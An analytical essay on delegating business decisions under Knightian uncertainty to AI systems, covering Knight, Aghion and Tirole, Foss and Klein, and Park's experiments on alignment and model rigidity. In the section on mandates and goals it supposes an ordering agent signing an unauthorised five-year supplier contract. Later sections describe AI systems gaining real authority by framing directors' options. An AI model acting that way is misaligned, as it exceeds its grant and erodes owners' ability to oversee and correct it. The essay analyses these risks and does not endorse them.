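# Delegating judgment under radical uncertainty to AI systems inside firms

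## Risk, uncertainty and delegated decisions in a firm

Delegating in a firm means handing over a decision right, the authority to make a given kind of decision. Owners delegate to managers, managers delegate to staff, and firms now delegate to software. AI systems reorder stock, rank job applicants, set prices and draft advice on strategy. Some are AI agents, which pursue a goal by taking actions, such as placing an order or sending a message, without a person approving each step.

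Whether delegating a decision makes sense depends a good deal on what anyone can know beforehand about how it will turn out. Economists usually start from the distinction Frank Knight drew in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921) between risk, where someone can measure the odds, and uncertainty, where nobody can. They still disagree about what Knight meant, and some think the distinction is empty.

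### Knight's three kinds of probability

Knight sorted probabilities by how people can know them. An a priori probability comes from calculation alone. Someone who knows that a die is perfect can calculate that a six has one chance in six, and Knight thought it would be ridiculous to throw the die a few hundred thousand times to check. The throws differ only in factors that really are indeterminate. Such cases almost never occur in business.

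A statistical probability comes from counting. An insurer with good records can say roughly what share of a town's buildings burned in past years and expect much the same next year, though nobody could work out that share from first principles. Buildings differ in ways that throws of a die do not, so the insurer sorts them into groups that are as uniform as possible, then adjusts the rate for each building's peculiarities.

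That leaves the estimate, where there is "no valid basis of any kind for classifying instances". Knight's example is a manufacturer deciding whether to spend heavily on enlarging the works. The manufacturer measures what can be measured and forms an opinion. The chance that this opinion is wrong cannot be calculated, and it cannot be tabulated from other cases because too few are similar enough. Knight kept the word "probability" for estimates only because he saw no hope of changing the usage.

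His best illustration of a harmless hazard comes from the nineteenth-century German economist Hans von Mangoldt. Champagne bottles burst in the cellar, and producers don't know which ones will, but they know from experience about what share will. If 8% burst and each bottle costs €5 to fill and store, every surviving bottle costs 5 ÷ 0.92, or about €5.43, and the producer sets the price from there. This is safe when the number of bottles is large. If bottles burst independently with probability p, the share that bursts among n bottles has a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread around the average) of √(p(1 − p)/n). For a hundred bottles that is 2.7 percentage points, so a loss anywhere between 3% and 13% would be normal. For a hundred thousand bottles it is under a tenth of a point, and the loss will nearly always fall between 7.8% and 8.2%. A small producer can get the same steadiness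 by pooling losses with other producers, which is how insurance works.

A known loss is a cost, like wages. Competitors can all price it, so no one earns a profit by bearing it. Knight reserved the word "risk" for such cases and traced profit to cases where losses can't be priced this way, which he called "uncertainty".

Knight contrasted the risk of champagne bottles bursting with the uncertainty a manufacturer faces in deciding whether to expand, but a champagne house faces both. Its founder had to decide whether to buy vineyards, dig cellars and enter the business at all. Records of burst bottles had no bearing on whether the venture would be profitable, and an insurer would have had no pool of similar ventures from which to price coverage.

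Knight thought that statistical probabilities and estimates differ only in degree. He saw every gradation between a well-sorted group of fire hazards and a unique act of judgment, and thought that neither extreme ever quite occurs. Most of a firm's decisions lie somewhere in the middle.

### Missing odds, missing outcomes and the wrong comparison

A manager who calls a decision "uncertain" may mean several different things. The management scholar Nicolai Foss objects in *How is strategy useful in a world of Knightian uncertainty* (2024) that the usual definition, uncertainty that is not risk, covers both not knowing the probabilities and not having a full list of possible outcomes. A manager can also have plenty of data but be unsure which of it applies.

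*Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (Ellsberg, 1961) illustrates choice under unknown odds with an urn of 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other sixty are black and yellow in an undisclosed proportion. In the version on the economics teaching site EconPort, a winning bet pays $100 and a losing one pays nothing. The player first chooses between a bet on red and a bet on black, and then, with the same urn, between a bet that wins on red or yellow and a bet that wins on black or yellow.

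Many people choose red over black in the first choice and black-or-yellow over red-or-yellow in the second. Each choice looks sensible on its own, because it favors the bet with a known number of winning balls. Red has exactly thirty, while black has anywhere from none to sixty. Black-or-yellow has exactly sixty, while red-or-yellow has anywhere from thirty to ninety. But no set of probabilities is consistent with both choices. Preferring red to black implies P(red) > P(black), and adding P(yellow) to both sides gives P(red or yellow) > P(black or yellow), so the same person should also prefer red-or-yellow.

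Ellsberg called this behaviour deliberate and orderly, and thought a simple decision rule could describe it. It also counts against Knight's view that, where a single case is at stake, whether the odds are measurable makes no difference to conduct. Knight gave the example of a man who knows only that an urn contains red and black balls, and said he would have to bet as if the chances were equal. Ellsberg's players face a single draw, yet their choices depend on whether the odds are measurable.

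In Ellsberg's urn, though, the decision-maker knows everything that can happen. The ball will be one of three colours, and the bet will pay $100 or nothing. Ellsberg was challenging the axioms of the statistician Leonard Savage. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), Savage requires the decision-maker to list every state the world might be in (the state space), every available act, and what each act would lead to in each state. His example is a cook who has broken five good eggs into a bowl and holds a sixth that may be rotten. The cook can break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer first, or throw it away. The two states, three acts and six consequences completely describe the problem. Savage called a problem reduced to this size a "small world", and he thought it would be absurd to plan a whole life in the same way.

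A company thinking of opening in another country has no table of possible outcomes and their probabilities. In *Radical Uncertainty* (2020), the economist John Kay and Mervyn King, a former governor of the Bank of England, argue that people often cannot say what all the possibilities are, let alone how likely each one is. Amar Bhidé's *Uncertainty and Enterprise* (2025) agrees with them on most points but doubts the word "radical", since unmeasurable uncertainty is ordinary and Knight's own example was a capacity expansion. Bhidé is right that it is common, but the word is still useful if it distinguishes cases where some outcomes are unknown from cases where only the odds are unknown. Market entry is radically uncertain in this stronger sense, unlike a bet on the color of a ball drawn from an urn, where the possible colors are known.

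Scholars disagree about whether Knight's uncertainty means that the possible outcomes are unknown or only that their probabilities are. *Frank Knight on Risk, Uncertainty, and the Firm* (Langlois and Cosgel, 1993) argues that the outcomes themselves are unknown. It contrasts Knight's uncertainty, in which nobody has the categories yet, with George Akerlof's model of the used-car market, in which sellers know more than buyers but everyone agrees that some cars are lemons and on what a lemon is. *Chance, probability, and uncertainty at the edge of human reasoning* (Townsend, Hunt and Rady, 2024), which also draws on Knight's unpublished notes and letters, goes further. It argues that entrepreneurs change what is possible by acting, so even a very well-informed person could not list all the outcomes. Affiliates of Harvard Kennedy School (2024), by contrast, use "Knightian uncertainty" for cases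 in which people can imagine the outcomes but cannot attach probabilities to them. Knight's remark about classifying instances favours Langlois and Cosgel's reading, but his next chapter gives some support to the probability reading, because he defines risk there by whether the distribution of outcomes in a group of cases is known.

Someone facing an Ellsberg urn can fall back on a cautious rule such as maximin, which means choosing the act whose worst result is least bad. According to the Harvard work, this rule can sacrifice very large benefits, but a person can at least apply it. Maximin can't be applied when nobody can list the possible outcomes, because the worst one is then unknown.

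A further doubt is whether past cases are comparable, and more data does not always resolve it. A reference class is the set of past cases from which someone estimates a probability. Knight borrowed an example from a statistics textbook, in which American soldiers in the Philippines died at a lower rate than the general population of the United States. This does not show that the islands were healthier, because the general population includes the old and the sick, whom an army mostly excludes. Sorting cases more finely helps, but leaves fewer cases in each group. Knight also saw a paradox in taking this to its limit: if the members of a group were alike in every respect, they would all have the same outcome and there would be no probability left to estimate. Broader groups are always available. "It is always possible to form classes if the bars are let down," he wrote, but he found it hard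 to imagine a manager acting on, for example, the share of all factory extensions that succeed.

### The Bayesian reply

The standard reply, which Bhidé traces through the philosopher Frank Ramsey, Savage and the economist Milton Friedman, is now called Bayesian. In this view, a probability is a degree of belief, which other people can infer from the bets a person would accept. Since a person can bet on any event, unique or not, every event has a probability and Knight's separate category disappears.

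The argument for holding beliefs as probabilities is the "Dutch book". Suppose the next ball must be red or black, and someone sells two tickets for $40 each, one paying $100 if the ball is red and the other paying $100 if it is black. A buyer can take both for $80 and collect $100 whichever color comes up, so the seller is certain to lose $20. To avoid such sure losses, the two prices have to add up to $100, just as the probabilities of red and black add up to 1.

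The reply is strong when applied to a firm. Suppose that entering a country costs €50 million and that success would be worth €200 million, while failure would return nothing. An owner who cares only about expected value should enter if the chance of success exceeds one in four. A board that votes to enter has acted as if the chance were above one in four, even if no director stated a probability. If the board does state one, others can at least challenge it.

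A Dutch book, however, works only against a person who will both buy and sell at the same price. Someone who would pay at most $40 for either ticket, and would sell either for no less than $60, is safe from a sure loss and still has no single probability for red. Consistency also doesn't make a belief accurate. One director can put a venture's chance of success at 25% and another at 60%, and both can be consistent. If the venture happens only once, it can't produce a record that shows which of them judges well. Bhidé regards most such numbers as figures of speech that express confidence, and sees no evidence that people who do without them go bankrupt.

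The Bayesian objection also overlooks that somebody must think of an event before assigning it a probability. Langlois and Cosgel stress that Knight separated two acts of judgment, forming a view of what may happen and then rating how far to trust that view. He accepted that the rating takes the form of a probability, and remarked that businessmen make such ratings all the time, but he denied that judgment consists only of the rating. The Bayesian objection therefore does not fully apply to Knight's position.

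The insurer stays away from new ventures for the same reason. Two parties can write a contract about whether a house burns down because both know what that means, but they cannot write one about possibilities that neither has yet described. Langlois and Cosgel think firms exist because, when the categories for describing what might happen are missing, people cannot settle matters through simple contracts at a price and somebody has to take charge.

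### Judging the people who judge

Knight explained the firm by first imagining an economy without uncertainty. It might still have managers to coordinate the work, but they would be labourers doing a routine job. Once uncertainty enters, deciding what to do becomes more important than doing it. Working groups put those with the best judgment in charge, and these people guarantee everyone else a fixed wage and take the resulting profit or loss.

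Economists long read Knight's theory of the firm as one in which the bold insure the timid. Langlois and Cosgel call that reading "flat-out wrong" and argue that the theory is about skill in judgment. They overstate this a little, because Knight did describe a guarantee that the venturesome give to the doubtful, and he called it the most fundamental change of all in the form of organisation. But when he turns to large companies, his explanation rests mostly on skill.

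The head of a large company faces decisions that fit no class of similar cases. Knight's answer is that the head stops trying to classify the decisions and classifies the people who make them. "Business judgment is chiefly judgment of men," Knight wrote. A foreman cannot foresee which irregularities a machine operator will meet next month, but can foresee rather well whether that operator will cope. A superintendent judges the foreman in the same way, and need not be capable of doing the foreman's job. So it goes up to the hired general manager, whose work Knight also called routine, since it consists of exercising one's best judgment and leaving the consequences to others. The responsible decision was the owners' choice of that manager. Knight therefore denied that companies separate control from the bearing of losses: the owners lose the money, and the owners made the decision that counted.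 (Later writers divide this into the original judgment of owners and the derived judgment of those who act under their grant.)

The method looks like statistics because it groups one person's many decisions and estimates how often they come out right, but Knight warned that nobody could calculate the result. He thought that employers used evidence of past performance where they had it, but that they seldom had much and their final choice was close to intuition, like reading a mood in somebody's face.

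Neither half of that account fits an AI system. It has no face for an employer to read, but a firm can run the same system over thousands of old cases and count the mistakes, which no employer could do with a candidate for foreman. Where the cases resemble one another, this probably makes software easier to judge than a person. For a decision unlike any earlier one, the employer has less to go on than Knight supposed. Knight's remarks on machines do not help much here, because he expected machinery to take over purely routine operations and thought the person tending the machine would always keep some work that called for conscious judgment. His scheme did not include a machine that deals with irregularities itself.

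### The right to decide and the power to decide

The person with the right to make a decision in a firm often does not control it. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) calls the right to decide formal authority and effective control over decisions real authority. For example, shareholders have limited control over their board, top executives may dominate the board, and those executives often approve whatever the divisions propose.

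Their model has a superior and a subordinate who must choose one project out of several, or none. The projects look identical until someone investigates, and at least one would be very bad. The superior learns what they are worth with probability E and the subordinate with probability e, and each can raise the chance by taking more trouble. Suppose the superior keeps the formal right to decide. If she is informed, she picks her own favourite, worth B to her. If only the subordinate is informed, she accepts his favourite, because a blind pick might land on the bad project, while his choice is worth on average a fraction α of B. The closer α is to 1, the better his interests match hers. Her expected gain is

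E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B, less the cost of her own investigating.

In Aghion and Tirole's model, the subordinate has real authority with probability (1 − E)·e, where E is the probability that the superior is informed and e the probability that the subordinate is. If a manager signs off every recommendation from a ranking program but looks properly into only 5% of them, and the program has usable information in 90% of cases, the program in effect decides 0.95 × 0.9, or about 86%, of the time. Aghion and Tirole list overload and urgency among the factors that shift real authority to subordinates, and a firm that automates to save managers' time introduces both.

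Their argument for delegating carries over to software less well than their account of rubber-stamping, which depends on who has the information and needs no assumption about motives. A subordinate who expects to be overruled has less reason to investigate. In the model, his reward for effort is proportional to 1 − E, so he works less when his superior checks everything, and giving him the formal right to decide restores his initiative. It can also make the job more attractive to him. A ranking program does not work less when a manager overrules it, so these two benefits mostly disappear for software. The remaining benefit of delegating is the time the superior saves, which must be weighed against her loss of control.

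### One retailer, three decisions

A hypothetical grocery chain has 200 shops, all in one country. It must reorder stock every night and shortlist job applicants throughout the year, and this year its board is considering whether to open in a second country.

The reorders resemble the burst bottles. With 5,000 products in each shop, the chain makes a million small decisions a night, and by the next evening it knows whether each one left the shelf empty or goods unsold. This is statistical probability, with a short list of outcomes and a record that grows daily. (The cost of a mistake in either direction is a separate calculation.) But the formula for n bottles assumed that they burst independently, whereas a heatwave empties the drinks shelves in all 200 shops at once, so the errors add up instead of cancelling. A new product has no record, so the chain must use that of a product someone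 thinks is similar. Knight also distinguished ordinary error from an occurrence so revolutionary that nobody expected it, such as the start of a pandemic, when last year's sales are the wrong reference class.

Shortlisting is a repeated decision too, but having many cases helps less here. Before anyone can count successes, someone has to decide whether a good employee is one who stays, one who sells more or one whom colleagues want to work with. The results take months or years to appear, and only for people the chain hired, so it never learns how the rejected applicants would have done. The choice of reference class also affects every case. An applicant for shop manager may be a former army officer, a person with no retail experience and a resident of a town where previous managers left quickly, and each grouping suggests a different chance of success. Shortlisting cashiers, of whom the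 chain hires hundreds, is closer to a statistical problem. Choosing a head of buying is an estimate in Knight's full sense, and it is also the judgment of other people's judgment that he placed at the centre of the firm. If software ranks 400 applicants and the manager reads only the top twenty, she keeps the formal right to choose, but the ranking has already excluded the other 380.

Entering the second country is at the far end of the range from risk to uncertainty. Foss argues that no experiment can turn a strategic decision into risk if the firm can try it only once and the decision changes the conditions under which the firm makes it. His example is Thomas Edison's electric lighting business. Edison and his assistants could test one filament after another, but they could not test the decision to replace gaslight in lower Manhattan, for which they had few data and a handful of analogies,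 mostly with gas. The grocery chain can likewise open a pilot shop to learn about rents, wages and what people there eat for breakfast. But it cannot learn from one shop how the local chains will respond to a hundred, or what the government will do if they complain. Some parts of the venture are ordinary risks that the chain can insure, such as fire in the new warehouses. For the rest, the chain has no odds for its rivals' reaction, the success rate of "similar" entries depends on which entries the analyst counts, and nobody has thought of some of the things that will matter.

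The board has the formal right to make this decision. But if an AI system has picked the candidate countries, chosen the comparisons and written the scenarios, and the directors have an hour to discuss the decision, they are in the position of Aghion and Tirole's uninformed superior, who relies on a better-informed subordinate. For reorders, a million results a night would show whether the system deserved that trust, but the firm has no such record for choosing a second country.

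## The argument that owners cannot hand over final judgment

One group of economists would let the directors use an AI system to analyse the second country, recommend entry and even carry it out, but holds that they can't pass on the decision to rely on the system. Nicolai Foss, Kirsten Foss and Peter Klein worked out this position for human employees long before firms had AI agents. In *Original and Derived Judgment* (2006), they argue that original judgment, meaning judgment about ends, the use of assets and who may decide what, belongs to owners alone. Owners can grant employees a wide range of decision rights, and the employees then exercise derived judgment within that grant.

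### Judgment that nobody can buy

The argument starts from Knight and the Austrian school of economics of Ludwig von Mises and Friedrich Hayek. Foss, Klein and Linder (2013), in *Organizations and Markets*, use "judgment" for business decisions made when neither the range of possible outcomes nor their likelihood is known. They regard it as partly tacit, so nobody can write it down as a set of rules. They also distinguish it from boldness, charisma and inventiveness. Someone without those traits still needs it to run an established business.

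Ronald Coase, whose 1937 article began the modern economic study of why firms exist, imagined a system in which people bought all advice and knowledge as they needed it. Foss and colleagues reply that the buyer still has to judge whether to follow the advice. Suppose the owner of the grocery chain pays a consultant, who recommends Portugal. The owner can pay a second consultant to assess the first, but must then decide how far to trust the second. Hiring advisers only postpones the owner's judgment, whether the advisers are people or AI systems.

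People with good judgment, conversely, can't sell it. Someone convinced that a venture will work often can't convince lenders, and no employer can calculate what the conviction adds to output and pay a wage for it. So that person has to start a firm and own the assets the venture needs. Ownership matters in this theory because a lease or an employment contract covers only some situations, and whoever owns the asset decides in the rest.

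Delegation lets a firm act on knowledge its owner lacks. The owner of 200 shops can't know that roadworks will keep customers away from one of them next week. The shop's manager does know, and a manager with authority over orders can adjust them without explaining why to head office. Foss and his co-authors call such managers "proxy-entrepreneurs". Foss and Klein (2012), in *Internal organization*, favour giving employees at every level a good deal of discretion, because markets have become more variable and firms need quick, adaptive decisions from people with different knowledge. But managers can use that discretion to find new ways of extracting money from the firm as well as to find new business, and two of them may unknowingly do the same work. Owners therefore need rewards, penalties and rules for disputes that encourage managers to use their discretion productively.

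An owner can cancel any delegation of authority, however broad. Foss and colleagues point out that owners can't convincingly promise never to interfere, because little stops them from breaking the promise later. For Foss and colleagues, this is mainly a drawback, since a manager without the last word has less reason to try hard than an independent trader. But it also explains why original judgment stays with the owner. An owner can give it up only by selling the firm, which passes it to the buyer.

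### Klein's argument about AI

Klein, now at Baylor University, extended the argument to AI in several talks and short articles. The fullest version is *No Country for Old Probability Theorists*, an undated Mises Institute post. He begins with the owner, who has final authority over the firm's resources and can lend part of that authority to an agent, "human or otherwise". The agent can't hire or fire itself or change the scope of its authority. Large language models, which underlie most current AI agents, write by predicting the next word from the words so far, so Klein argues that they handle risk but not Knightian uncertainty. He concludes that AI agents can hold derived judgment but not original judgment. He grants in passing that it is "hotly contested" whether such systems can produce real novelty or cope with a state space that nobody has defined.

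Klein illustrates that delegating is itself a decision with Anton Chigurh, the killer in Cormac McCarthy's novel *No Country for Old Men*, who tosses a coin to settle whether a victim dies. The toss is random, but Chigurh chose to make it, and one victim tells him that the coin has no say in it. Similarly, a board that adopts whatever its AI system recommends has decided to do so.

The step about prediction is weak. Klein's post describes an agent's judgment as making decisions under uncertainty. If language models worked only under risk, they couldn't exercise derived judgment either, and half of his conclusion would fail. The step also confuses two sets of probabilities. A model computes probabilities for the next word of a memo about Portugal, not the probability that the Portuguese shops will make money. A board that acts on the memo faces as much uncertainty as if a consultant had written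 it. The point about the agent's scope is still enough to support the other half of the conclusion.

Klein also counts the choice of reference class as human judgment. In his example, someone has to decide that a house's timber walls affect its fire risk and that its yellow paint doesn't. This supports his argument less than he suggests, because a model trained on fire records would learn to ignore paint without being told to. But people still have to decide which records to keep.

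Klein's other statements differ on whether AI can exercise judgment. In a February talk in Oklahoma City, *Entrepreneurship and Free Markets in the Age of AI* (2026), he argued that thinking machines can only mimic the judgment and ownership that markets require. According to The Misesian, the Mises Institute's magazine, he held that AI cannot exercise judgment at all. By July, in *The Economics of AI* (2026), he allowed that an AI exercises derived judgment, though it can never decide whether to be an entrepreneur. In August he wrote in Baylor University's *AI and Human Judgment* (2026) that AI "excels at derived judgment". The later wording fits Foss and Klein's theory better, because employees in that theory exercise judgment without being owners.

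### Mandates and goals

Klein's statements combine a claim about authority with a claim about ends, and an argument against one may leave the other untouched.

The claim about authority is that an agent has no right to set or widen its own mandate. This applies to a human manager, however capable, as much as to software. An ordering agent with access to the chain's supplier accounts might commit the chain to a five-year contract that nobody authorised, as a manager might, but it would have no right to do so, and the owner could take away its access the next morning. An agent could gain the right to set its own mandate only by becoming an owner.

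The claim about ends is that AI can find means but can't choose goals. Klein takes from Mises the idea that action is purposeful behaviour aimed at chosen ends. In the grocery chain, one such choice is how to weigh empty shelves against wasted food. If a missed sale of bread costs €2 and an unsold loaf costs €1, the standard stocking formula is to carry enough to meet all demand on 2 ÷ (2 + 1) of days, or two days in three. An AI system can work out how many loaves that takes. Owners who dislike waste for its own sake might count each unsold loaf as a loss of €4, and the same formula then gives 2 ÷ (2 + 4), or one day in three. Sales data can't show whether the owners ought to use €1 or €4.

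Neither claim depends on how accurate the AI is. Even if its forecasts were always right, the owners could still switch it off, and somebody would still have to say how much a wasted loaf matters. So the view sets no limit on the share of decisions that a firm automates. A chain could let software place a million orders a night with nobody checking them. It could also let software pick the second country, provided the owners chose that arrangement and can end it. The power to end it is less useful when software picks the country, however. If an ordering agent performs badly tonight, the owners can withdraw its authority tomorrow and lose little, but withdrawing an agent's authority after it has spent €50 million on shops doesn't bring the money back.

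Klein's practical advice is much stricter than his theory requires. In the Baylor University article, he wants people who bear responsibility for the outcome to make final decisions, and he says that firms cannot delegate authority to software. But owners of large companies make few final decisions themselves, and Foss and Klein want employees to make more of them. The advice therefore needs other support, such as legal responsibility or people's tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output, which Klein also mentions.

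### Whether evidence could refute it

*Inhuman Entrepreneurial Judgment and the Entrepreneur of the Gaps* (2026), a paper in the research series of Southern Methodist University's business school, argues against the idea that AI can't display entrepreneurial judgment. The title alludes to the "god of the gaps", a name for arguments that credit God with whatever science hasn't yet explained, which leaves less to credit to God as science advances. An economist who defines entrepreneurial judgment as the part machines can't do risks the same retreat. The paper tries to make the claim about AI testable, and concludes that evidence is already refuting it by any standard.

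The complaint is older than language models. Lien (2006), in *Is Judgment Measurable?*, a post on Foss and Klein's own blog, found their theory plausible but worried, as an empirical researcher, that judgment is visible only in the outcomes it is supposed to produce. If an owner's profits are the only evidence of good judgment, good judgment can't explain the profits. Rapp (2022), in *From Knightian uncertainty to real‐structuredness*, wants to extend the theory but still calls its central notion "virtually a black box". Sarasvathy and Dew (2013), in *Without judgment*, think judgment consists of procedural knowledge, the things that expert entrepreneurs know how to do. If they are right, researchers can study judgment directly, and it is hard to see why software couldn't learn a good part of it.

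The paper's constructive argument links judgment to the economist George Stigler's theory of search. A buyer in Stigler's model collects price quotes until one more is no longer worth the trouble. If prices are spread evenly between €100 and €200, the lowest of n quotes will on average be 100 + 100 ÷ (n + 1) euros. That is €150 for one quote, €133 for two, €125 for three and €120 for four. If each quote takes €6 worth of time, the third is worth getting because it saves about €8, but the fourth saves only €5. At one cent a quote, the buyer should collect 99. The paper also likens the architecture of language models to constrained maximisation, which means getting as much as possible of something within a limit. On this account, an entrepreneur's judgment looks like a search under constraints that takes a person time and effort, and that machines can do with little of either.

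A follower of Knight will reply that the buyer already knows what the product is and how prices vary, so the example involves risk rather than uncertainty. That is correct about the model but less convincing about entrepreneurs, who spend a lot of time searching through suppliers, sites and products that somebody could in principle have listed.

The paper makes the February claim that AI can't exercise judgment hard to maintain, and Klein himself soon spoke differently. No result could refute the claim about authority, just as no amount of skill gives a tenant the right to sell the house. This isn't a flaw in a claim about rights, but it also means a board can't use the claim to decide how much to delegate.

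The claim about ends is the contestable one. Someone could give an agent €10,000 and tell it to make money, and the agent could pick a product, find a supplier, open an online shop and, six months later, replace the product with a better one. Klein can say that the person chose the end and the agent only found the means. But if an investor gave a human founder money on the same terms, nearly everybody would call the founder's work entrepreneurship. If defenders credit every such case to whoever switched the agent on, they have turned the claim about ends into the claim about authority, and the comparison in the paper's title is fair.

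### Authority on paper

Even if owners keep the final right, as Klein argues, it may give them little control. Unlike Chigurh's coin, an AI system may have far more information than the directors relying on it, and in Aghion and Tirole's model real authority goes to the better informed. Park (2026), an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, argues in *Behavioural feasible set* that a system which proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority while managers keep the sign-off. If the system offers Portugal, Spain and Ireland and compares them by how soon each would repay the investment, the directors can choose freely among the three but may never discuss Poland, buying a local chain or staying in the home market.

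Human subordinates do this too, and in Foss and Klein's theory, owners handle it by judging their subordinates' judgment. That is harder with AI. *Hayek had one agent in mind*, a 2026 essay on AI agents in markets, warns that people who delegate may understand less about why an agent acted even while results improve, which affects when they override it. In a paper for the Kansas City Fed's Jackson Hole symposium, the Princeton economist Brunnermeier (2026) describes a lopsided relationship in which AI agents can learn how people think and respond, while people may be unable to anticipate the agents. Knight's employer judged the foreman, but an AI agent may instead be the one judging its employer. Even for human employees, Austrian writers have said little about how owners judge other people's judgment, as Foss and colleagues concede.

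The owner also has less influence over the delegate. Before a firm gets a commercial model, the vendor has trained it towards values such as safety and honesty, a process called alignment. The firm can rewrite its prompts and workflows, and its staff can rephrase their questions, but neither can redo the training. Park calls this "stacked delegation". An owner unhappy with a manager's priorities can change the manager's bonus, but has no equivalent for an AI system. So even if Klein is right that AI chooses no ends of its own, the ends built into the system may be the vendor's.

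Park's "behavioural feasible set" is the range of recommendations that a firm can get out of a system after such training. Take a choice between two options, A and B. Let p₀ be the probability that the system recommends B when asked neutrally, and p the probability once the firm has added context. Park measures the distance between the two with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, and assumes that the vendor's training sets a limit κ on it:

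p·ln(p/p₀) + (1 − p)·ln((1 − p)/(1 − p₀)) ≤ κ

To reverse the recommendation, the firm has to push p below one half, so κ must be at least the distance from p₀ to one half. That distance is ½·ln(1/(4p₀(1 − p₀))), which is 0.51 when p₀ is 0.90, 1.61 when it is 0.99 and 2.76 when it is 0.999. The stronger the system's initial preference for B, the larger κ must be.

Nobody outside the vendor can observe κ, so Park tested whether pressure changed the models' answers. He wrote 20 business dilemmas in six areas, including physical safety, honesty and privacy. In one, tests at a food plant show contamination that is below the legal limit but rising, and the firm can either keep producing and monitor it or halt production to find the source. In every dilemma, option B was the choice in line with vendors' published values, which in this case was the halt. He posed each dilemma neutrally and then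 with one of three added pressures: shareholder returns, competition from rivals, or a crisis in which bankruptcy was likely within months. He ran each version 50 times on each of four models. Two were commercial models, GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. The other two were Meta's Llama 3.1 8B before and after its instruction and alignment training, so that comparing them would show what the training changed.

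| Model | Dilemmas where it leaned to B at first | Average probability of B in those, before and after pressure | Reversals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama before training | 10 of 20 | 0.58 → 0.43 | 20 of 30 |
| Llama after training | 19 of 20 | 0.92 → 0.82 | 5 of 57 |
| GPT | 20 of 20 | 1.00 → 0.74 | 15 of 60 |
| Claude | 20 of 20 | 1.00 → 0.98 | 1 of 60 |

Park concludes that alignment makes models much less able to change their advice, but the averages support a weaker conclusion. Untrained Llama reversed itself two times in three, but it started at 0.58, close to chance, and pressure moved it by 15 points. GPT moved by 26 points and reversed less often because it started further from 0.5. Claude, however, was rigid. In 59 of its 60 tests, none of the 50 answers was option A.

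It is also unclear that rigidity was a fault. None of the pressures added new facts about the contamination, and a good human adviser might well have told a nearly bankrupt food company to stop the line anyway. A fairer test of flexibility would add information that should change the answer, such as a second laboratory's finding that the first had made an error. Park's claim that better prompting can't solve the problem also goes beyond his evidence. He tried three short, generic prompts, and in his model the claim holds by assumption, because only the vendor can change κ. A firm that wrote its own policy for such cases and told the system to apply it might do better. The AI models tested were small, and their vendors have since released much stronger systems.

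His other experiment comes closer to the question of ends. Llama, before and after training, ranked five groups in eight decisions, such as how to cut costs, after reading a one-line request from each group. Before training, the model put shareholders first in 69% of rankings and customers first in 8%. Afterwards it put shareholders first in 28% and customers first in 42%, and shareholders' average place fell from 1.8 to 3.0 out of five. Training changed which groups the model favoured, and shareholders lost the most, but the rankings didn't become noticeably more even. Park's prompts never said whose interests should come first, so the results show the default a manager would get by asking for advice without specifying this. A board could easily specify it, but the experiment doesn't show whether the model would then obey.

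No managers took part in either experiment, so Park's results don't measure how often people give way to a system that frames their choices. They do suggest that, where people give way, some of the priorities will be the vendor's. The choice of vendor also seems to matter, since in dilemmas about harm to third parties, pressure reversed GPT's advice in 78% of tests and Claude's in 11%. Park recommends that firms run such tests before granting a system any authority, repeat them whenever the vendor updates the model, and not let AI rank the options where its range proves narrow. Owners who accept Foss and Klein's view need to judge the delegate, and these tests give them a practical way to do so, which the theory lacks.

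Park suspects that managers who can't agree on how to weigh safety against speed will be tempted to hand the decision to a system whose answers reliably favor one side, because that spares them the argument. In Klein's terms, these managers have still made a choice by delegating the decision.

On Park's neutral questions, GPT and Claude each answered all 20 dilemmas 50 times, and all 2,000 answers were option B. A board that asked a second vendor's system for its opinion as a safeguard would have learned nothing from it on these questions.

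## The argument that AI cannot judge futures unlike its data

Other management scholars make a more careful case than Klein's for doubting that AI can handle uncertainty. They argue that AI learns from records of the past, so firms should not trust its judgment about futures unlike that past. Evidence can count for or against this argument, unlike the claim about owners' authority.

### Four ways for a forecast to fail

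In *Are the Futures Computable?*, Townsend, Hunt and colleagues (2025) grant that AI can improve prediction and ask whether that helps entrepreneurs under Knightian uncertainty. They divide this uncertainty into four connected problems: actor ignorance, practical indeterminism, agentic novelty and competitive recursion. A grocery chain planning to enter Portugal would face all four.

Actor ignorance means that decision-makers don't know things that matter, and may not know to ask about them. The directors may not know that a Portuguese rival has just leased most of the refrigerated warehouses around Lisbon. AI probably helps most here, because it can read leases, planning applications and local newspapers that no director has time to read. It can't read what nobody wrote down, such as the rival's private intention to start a price war.

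Practical indeterminism means that even someone with all the available facts couldn't predict the result, because it depends on too many small events that haven't happened yet. For example, two similar shops open in the same week, but a burst water main closes one for a month, its customers get used to shopping elsewhere, and it never recovers.

Agentic novelty comes from people inventing things that nobody had anticipated. A bakery chain might begin delivering groceries with the morning bread, and a model trained on supermarkets' past competitors would have no sales record for such a rival.

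Competitive recursion arises because firms act on forecasts about one another, and acting on a forecast can make it false. Suppose a town can support one new supermarket, which would earn €2 million a year, while two would each lose €500,000. A system that forecasts €2 million is right only if no rival's system has found the same town. Game theory offers a solution in which each of two chains enters with a probability of 0.8 and neither can gain by changing its plan alone. But the expected profit from entering is then 2 × 0.2 − 0.5 × 0.8 = 0, so, as in Knight's example of the burst bottles, firms don't profit from a calculation that all their competitors can make.

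Townsend and colleagues link the limits of AI to "computational irreducibility", an idea made famous by the computer scientist Stephen Wolfram, which holds that the outcome of some processes can only be found by working through every step. Compound interest is not like this, because a formula gives the value of €100 after 30 years at 5% as 100 × 1.05³⁰, or about €432, without calculating each year in turn. Wolfram's contrasting example starts with a row of black and white cells and adds rows beneath it, colouring each new cell by a fixed rule that depends on the three cells above. The rule is simple, yet Wolfram argued that the only way to learn the pattern in the millionth row is to produce all the rows before it. If a market works like that, the only exact forecast is a complete simulation, and nobody has the data to run one.

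Irreducibility rules out less than it seems to, because a process that is irreducible in detail can still be predictable in outline. Knight's insurer, for example, can predict the overall rate of building fires without predicting each one. The limit also applies to people, since a director has no shortcut to the millionth row either. Townsend and colleagues, in their earlier article on Knight, similarly think that even an entrepreneur who forms and tests hypotheses will have only limited success when the future departs from the past. So the four problems give a board good reason to doubt an AI system's forecast for Portugal, without giving it any reason to think its own forecast is better.

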